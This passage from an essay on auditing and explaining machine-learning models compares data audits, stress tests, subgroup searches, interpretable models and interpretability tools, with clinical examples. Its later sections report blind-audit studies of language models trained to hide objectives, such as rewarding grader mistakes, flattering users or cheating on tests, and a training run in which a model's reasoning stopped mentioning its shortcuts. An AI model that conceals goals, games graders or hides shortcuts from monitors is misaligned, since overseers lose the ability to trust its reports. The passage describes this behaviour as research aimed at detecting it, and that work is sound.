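If a flag raises the probability of a problem, a clean review must lower it at least slightly. In the earlier calculation, the rise was large and the fall was small, so clean explanations do support a model, though often only weakly.

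### Which uses escape the charge

The displacement argument applies to some uses of explanations and not to others, even when the method and the model are the same:

| Use of the explanation | What the user takes on trust | What would replace the trust |
|---|---|---|
| Suggesting a test that someone then runs | Only that the test is worth its cost | Nothing more, since the test decides |
| Leaving low-ranked features untested | That the method ranks dangerous features highly | Tests of randomly chosen low-ranked features |
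| Sending a doubtful case for a biopsy or second opinion | That there will not be too many false alarms | A count of how many alarms prove justified |
| Overruling the model in a single case | That explanations look wrong more often when the model is wrong | A comparison with confirmed diagnoses |
| Approving a model because its explanations look sensible | That the method would have revealed a fault | A high, measured detection rate for faults that reviewers do not expect |
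| Describing the model's inner workings | That matching behaviour reflects matching steps | Direct study of the model's internal calculations |

Only the first use avoids unverified trust entirely. Referring doubtful cases comes close, because another check decides what happens to the patient, but cases that raise no doubt don't get that check. The remaining uses could be justified if someone collected the evidence in the last column, so the objection to them is missing measurements rather than opacity itself.

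People also use explanations to persuade, and this can produce unverified trust even in a model that deserves trust. In *Understanding (and) Machine Learning's Black Box Explanation Problems*, Boge cites a question that asked people at a conference to imagine they needed cancer surgery and choose between a human surgeon, with a 15% risk of death, and a robot whose workings nobody knew, with a 2% risk. All but one chose the human. Boge suggests that explanations could help save lives, medicine's ultimate aim, by making patients more willing to accept reliable methods.

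A soothing explanation might persuade patients to accept the robot, but it could be just as persuasive for a robot that killed 30% of its patients. Ferrario and Loi would not count the resulting trust as warranted, because they require trust to depend on the system's actual reliability. The people at the conference already had the 2% figure and still rejected the robot, so evidence of reliability is apparently not enough for everyone. Persuading such patients with an explanation may save some of their lives, but it gives them no new evidence that the robot is safe.

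## What other sources of insight could guide the tests?

Testers don't have to rely on post-hoc explanations to find out what a model depends on. They can ask how people collected the data, experiment on the model, choose a model simple enough to read, or study a network's internal parts. Insight has three jobs, which are to suggest dependences, to rank them, and to mark where the model stops being reliable. The alternatives compare roughly as follows:

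| Source of insight | Suggests dependences | Ranks them for this model | Marks limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| History of the data | Yes, if the records are good | No | Often |
| Stress tests | Only those the tester thinks of | Yes, among those tested | Within the range tested |
| Subgroup search | Yes, among recorded features | Yes | Only for groups in the data |
| Readable model | Yes | Yes | Partly |
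| Internal parts of a network | Sometimes | Weakly so far | Not yet shown |

### The history of the data

A data audit starts with the examples and doesn't require the model. For each class, the auditor asks who supplied the cases, what equipment they used and why those cases were included in the collection, then tabulates the answers against the labels. At the city hospital in the earlier example, 180 of the 200 patients with pneumonia (90%) had a tag on their scan, compared with 40 of the other 800 (5%). That gap would be hard to miss in a table, and the auditor could call the radiology department to find out the reason for it.

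The auditor can also measure how well a model could score using only the data's history, as Zech and colleagues did with a program given only the hospital each X-ray came from. Bergstrom and West came to doubt the criminal-face classifier just by looking at photographs and asking where they came from.

Data audits are most useful for finding the limits of a model's reliability. A faithful heat map can show that a model uses the tag, but the data's history shows why tags went with pneumonia, and therefore at which hospitals they won't. However, the history can't show whether the model uses the tag, because the same scans could have been used to train a model that relies only on the lung. An auditor who finds forty suspicious associations therefore can't tell from the audit which to test first.

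The auditor also has to trust the records. A table made from NarxCare's database would have repeated the mistake about the pets' prescriptions. And a hospital that buys a model often can't see the training data.

### Changing the input

A stress test changes something in the input and measures whether the output changes. In *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), the language model Gemma-3-27B was asked to explain a script containing a function with two parameters, named "max" and "min". Given 10 and 2, the function returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 responses. When the researchers' software renamed the parameters "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake in only 1 of 30. Names such as "upper" and "lower" also led to the mistake, while "multiplier" and "offset" suppressed it. Gemma was apparently relying on what the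 names suggested instead of working through the arithmetic.

The software found this behaviour without being told to look for it. It collects 30 responses to each of tens of thousands of prompts. A second language model then picks out something odd, proposes possible causes and tests them with 5 to 15 edited prompts. A full investigation costs about $1 to $2. Karvonen and colleagues think many of the resulting explanations are partly wrong or miss important causes, so they rely only on the measured effects of the edits.

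Tests this cheap reduce the need for insight. The skin-cancer team could afford only five of its fifty tests, so it had to trust a ranking for the other 45. If software could make all fifty changes at a similar price, the tests would cost around $100 in total, and the team wouldn't need the ranking. But a digital tint only imitates a different lamp, so some tests would still require someone to photograph the moles again.

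A tester can also use stress tests to find a model's limits, by strengthening the tint until the model starts to fail. The tester has to trust that the edit changes only what it is meant to change, and that the list of edits includes the dangerous one.

### Searching for subgroups

Software can search through combinations of features for groups of patients on whom a model performs poorly. If the software looks for high error rates, it needs confirmed diagnoses and enough patients in each group. It will also flag many groups by chance. Among the 760 two-attribute groups in the earlier example, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate would flag about 38 even if the model were equally accurate for everyone. The tester should therefore retest the model on new patients from any flagged group.

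Another kind of search needs no diagnoses, because it looks for groups whose predictions differ from what the model's treatment of each feature separately would imply. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, used this approach on models that predict outcomes after a stroke. Their script fits a sum to the model's log-odds, the logarithm of the odds that its predicted probability implies:

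$$\text{log-odds}(x) \approx c + \sum_i h_i(x_i) + \gamma\,G(x)$$

Here $c$ is a constant, $h_i$ is the separate effect of feature $i$, and $G(x)$ is 1 for patients in the group and 0 for everyone else. The number $\gamma$ measures how far the model departs from the sum for that group. The script builds groups one condition at a time, up to three, and reports a group if $|\gamma|$ is at least 0.5.

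To test it, Liu and Yang trained eight models on 25 clinical features of patients in a large stroke trial. They made three flawed copies of each model. One underestimated the risk for a subgroup, another reversed the effect of a known risk factor, and the third had an arbitrary jump in risk at some age, blood pressure or delay before treatment. In the subgroup flaw, $\gamma$ was −1, which turns a predicted risk of 50% into 27%. The script also checked for the other two kinds of flaw, and it found the flaw in all 24 copies.

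They also gave each of the 32 models to a language model, GPT-6 Astra, which could query the model but not see inside it. It audited every model three times and found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 audits. It put the flaw at the top of its list of problems in 68 of them, which is more useful to a tester with a small budget. This directly measures how well a method ranks dangerous faults, which nobody has measured for heat maps in ordinary use.

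The lists also contained many false alarms. Of the 24 audits of the sound models, 21 listed at least one problem, so a hospital would learn almost nothing from the fact that an audit had listed problems. Of the 1,089 reported problems that Liu and Yang could check on the models, 60% failed the check, although most of those were real irregularities too small to count.

Checking the reports makes them far more informative. Suppose a hospital flags a model only if the first problem on the list passes the check. That would have happened in at least 68 of the 72 audits of flawed models (94%) and in 6 of the 24 audits of sound ones (25%). If 20% of models are faulty, as in the earlier calculation, then

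$$P(\text{fault}\mid\text{flag}) \approx \frac{0.2\times0.94}{0.2\times0.94+0.8\times0.25} \approx 48\%, \qquad P(\text{fault}\mid\text{no flag}) \approx \frac{0.2\times0.06}{0.2\times0.06+0.8\times0.75} \approx 2\%$$

A clean review would then be real evidence that the model is sound, whereas in the invented example it left a 16% chance of a shortcut. But the conditions were favourable: most of the planted flaws were large, the people who wrote the script knew which three kinds to look for, and the prompt listed the same three kinds for GPT-6 Astra. Liu and Yang acknowledge that they did not measure what it would find without that hint. The three audits of each model always gave the same result on whether the planted flaw was there, so the 94% is effectively based on 24 flawed models.

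This kind of search also covers only recorded features. None of the 25 clinical features describes a scanner tag, and an X-ray doesn't come with a list of conditions to combine.

### Models that people can read

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, argued in a 2019 paper that people should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of trying to explain black-box ones. She reasoned that an explanation that matched a black box perfectly would make the black box unnecessary, and that an imperfect one would sometimes mislead. She also argued that simpler models are often about as accurate as complex ones when the data consist of meaningful features.

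The results from the stroke models support her claim about accuracy. Two of the four kinds of model, logistic regression and the explainable boosting machine, are readable. The explainable boosting machine adds up one curve for each feature and a limited number of interactions between pairs of features. The score below is the C statistic, measured on patients who joined the trial later. For a yes/no outcome, it is the same as the area under the ROC curve.

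| Model | Death or dependency | Death |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.794 | 0.794 |
| Explainable boosting machine | 0.794 | 0.794 |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 0.792 | 0.792 |
| Neural network | 0.791 | 0.789 |

A hospital choosing among these four would lose nothing by picking a readable one. The result doesn't apply to photographs or X-rays, because an individual pixel has no clinical meaning and a weighted sum of pixels would be neither readable nor very accurate.

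A readable model lists all its dependences with their sizes, so in principle it does the first two jobs completely. For example, the one flaw that GPT-6 Astra missed was in a logistic regression, where a disorder of spatial vision lowered the predicted risk of death instead of raising it. An auditor who could only query the model had to notice a small effect among 25 features. A doctor reading the formula would have seen that a known risk factor had a negative coefficient.

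Such a model still needs testing. The formula $f = 0.1 + 0.8T$ is very easy to read, but it missed most of the pneumonia cases at the rural hospital. People also overlook visible faults, as most of Kaur's data scientists did when they read the curves of an additive model.

A correct reading of a model also doesn't show which of its patterns are true of patients. Liu and Yang had GPT-6 Astra list every relationship in the eight sound models that doctors would not expect, and it found 601. Only 11% of these held in later patients, compared with 6% of randomly chosen pairs of features. Much of what the models had learned beyond the established risk factors was noise. Someone who reads a model therefore has to trust that its patterns will hold for new patients, or check them on new data.

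### Inside the network

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study a network's internal parts to work out what calculations it performs. They run the network on many inputs and record its activations, the numbers its units produce. A single unit usually responds to several unrelated things, so they often train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the activations as a combination of a few "features" from a very large set. They then look at the inputs that activate each feature most strongly and give it a label, such as "criticism of government". Another tool, the logit lens, translates the activations at an intermediate layer into the words the network seems about to produce. Circuit tracing maps how features at one layer affect features at the next.

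In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tested whether such tools help anyone predict a model's behaviour. They trained 720 small language models to make yes/no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten named fields of information. Each model followed a hidden rule that used one to four of the fields. An AI auditor saw a model's answers to ten inputs, sometimes with a tool's output for the same inputs, and had to predict the model's decisions on other inputs. The figures below are for models that gave no reasons for their answers. F1 measures how well the auditor identified the fields that mattered, with 100% for a perfect list.

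| Extra information | Correct predictions | F1 for the fields |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 61.6% |
| Gradients | 77.9% | 73.6% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 78.4% |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9% | 63.2% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 62.1% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 60.2% |

The two tools that helped were the closest to ordinary feature attribution. Relevance patching is a gradient-based method that scores each field's effect on the decision. Zhong and colleagues found that the other tools mostly detected which field the model was reading and its value, which the auditor already knew, rather than whether the field affected the decision.

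The auditor knew the ten fields from the start, so the experiment measured ranking, not discovery. When the auditor saw three example answers instead of ten, relevance patching improved predictions by about ten points. The advantage shrank as the auditor saw more examples, so ranking is less useful to testers who can run many queries.

Karvonen and colleagues tested three tools for reading a network's internals on behaviour that nobody had planted, such as Gemma's mistake about the function. An AI predictor had to say whether a given edit to the prompt would change the behaviour. It did no better with sparse autoencoders, or with either of two tools that describe activations in plain language, than it did by reading the conversation. One of the two description tools stated a causal link between the edited feature and the behaviour for only 0.6% of the edits that had an effect. The researchers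 did not let the predictor alter the network's activations, since that would have been close to running the experiment it was supposed to predict. The result therefore applies to reading a network's internals and provides little evidence about experimenting on them.

Users of these tools have to trust that a feature's label describes what the feature does in the network, much as users of a heat map have to trust the map. Oh and Jin add that even a correct account of a network's circuits describes only the network, so a hospital could not learn from it how another hospital uses its portable scanner.

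### Blind audits

The most direct way to compare all these sources is to hide a fault in a model and give investigators different tools for finding it. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues did this with human investigators in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a language model to pursue whatever the automated graders used in training tend to reward, including the graders' mistakes, and to conceal this. Four teams who didn't know the objective then investigated the model, and three found it. The fourth had neither the training data nor access to the model's internals.

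That comparison can't separate the value of the data from the value of the internal access, and four teams are too few to give a success rate. People also can't repeat an audit once they know the answer, so Anthropic, where many of the researchers worked, repeated it with AI agents. According to Anthropic's *building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a single agent found the objective 13% of the time, and pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. Four independent attempts would already include a success about 43% of the time:

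$$1 - 0.87^4 \approx 43\%$$

The agents were therefore probably failing in similar ways, or the pooling missed some correct answers. Anthropic reports that single agents tended to fixate on their early guesses. It also found that the most important tools were interpretability and searching the training data by meaning instead of exact words. In one audit, an internal tool led an agent to suspect the model recommended bottled water too often, and the agent confirmed this by talking to the model. The agent used the tool much as Lapuschkin and colleagues used their heat maps of horses.

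*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) extended the comparison to 56 models. Each had one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users or inventing citations, and most were trained not to disclose it. An AI investigator could chat with each model and use one extra tool before making ten guesses about the behaviour.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Audits with a correct guess |
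|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Having the model continue raw text, with a helper model writing many openings | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's side of a conversation, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Putting the first words of an answer in the model's mouth, with a helper | 51.6% |
| Altering the activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools all work without access to the model's internals. Without the helper, the same techniques did no better than ordinary chat. Internal tools were useful for some models. On average, five internal tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models where researchers had planted the behaviour with documents describing it and used the weaker training against confession. On models with the stronger training against confession, they lowered it by nearly four points.

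Sometimes the investigator had the right evidence but couldn't interpret it. One model cheated on programming problems by writing in the expected test answers. A sparse autoencoder picked out features about the format of programming competitions, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and missed the cheating. In another case, features about regulation led the investigator to ask the model about AI policy, and it identified a planted bias in 8 of 16 audits instead of 1 of 16. Two of the outside tools identified the bias in 15 of 16.

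These rankings depend heavily on how researchers made the models. Models in the easiest group had learned the behaviour from documents and could be induced to write similar ones. Raw text continuation found the behaviour in 86.6% of audits of this group. In the hardest group, which had learned from sample conversations, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points. *How to train your model organism* (2026) similarly reports a correlation of 0.79 between how readily a model expresses its planted bias and how often outside audits succeed. The model that Marks and colleagues trained had also learned from documents, which may partly explain why internal tools worked well on it.

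Every model in *AuditBench* has a fault, so it measures how often investigators find a fault but not how often they raise a false alarm. Each investigator made ten guesses, and as many as nine may have been wrong even in a successful audit, so a hospital would have to test all ten.

### What a model says about its own reasoning

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and this reasoning can either help or mislead an auditor. In the experiments by Zhong and colleagues, models' stated reasons raised the auditor's accuracy from 73.0% to 81.8% when the researchers had trained the models to give their true rule, a larger gain than any internal tool gave. When the researchers had trained the models to give a false rule, the stated reasons lowered accuracy from 75.0% to 73.1%. Other kinds of training can also make what a model writes differ from what it does. Google's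 *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run that put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning. Signs of shortcuts, meaning tricks that earn a good score without doing the task properly, rose by 26% in the model's solutions, while words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent. Anyone judging by the model's words alone would have thought it was becoming more honest. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them grew from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the total number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run without this pressure, talk of shortcuts stayed roughly constant.
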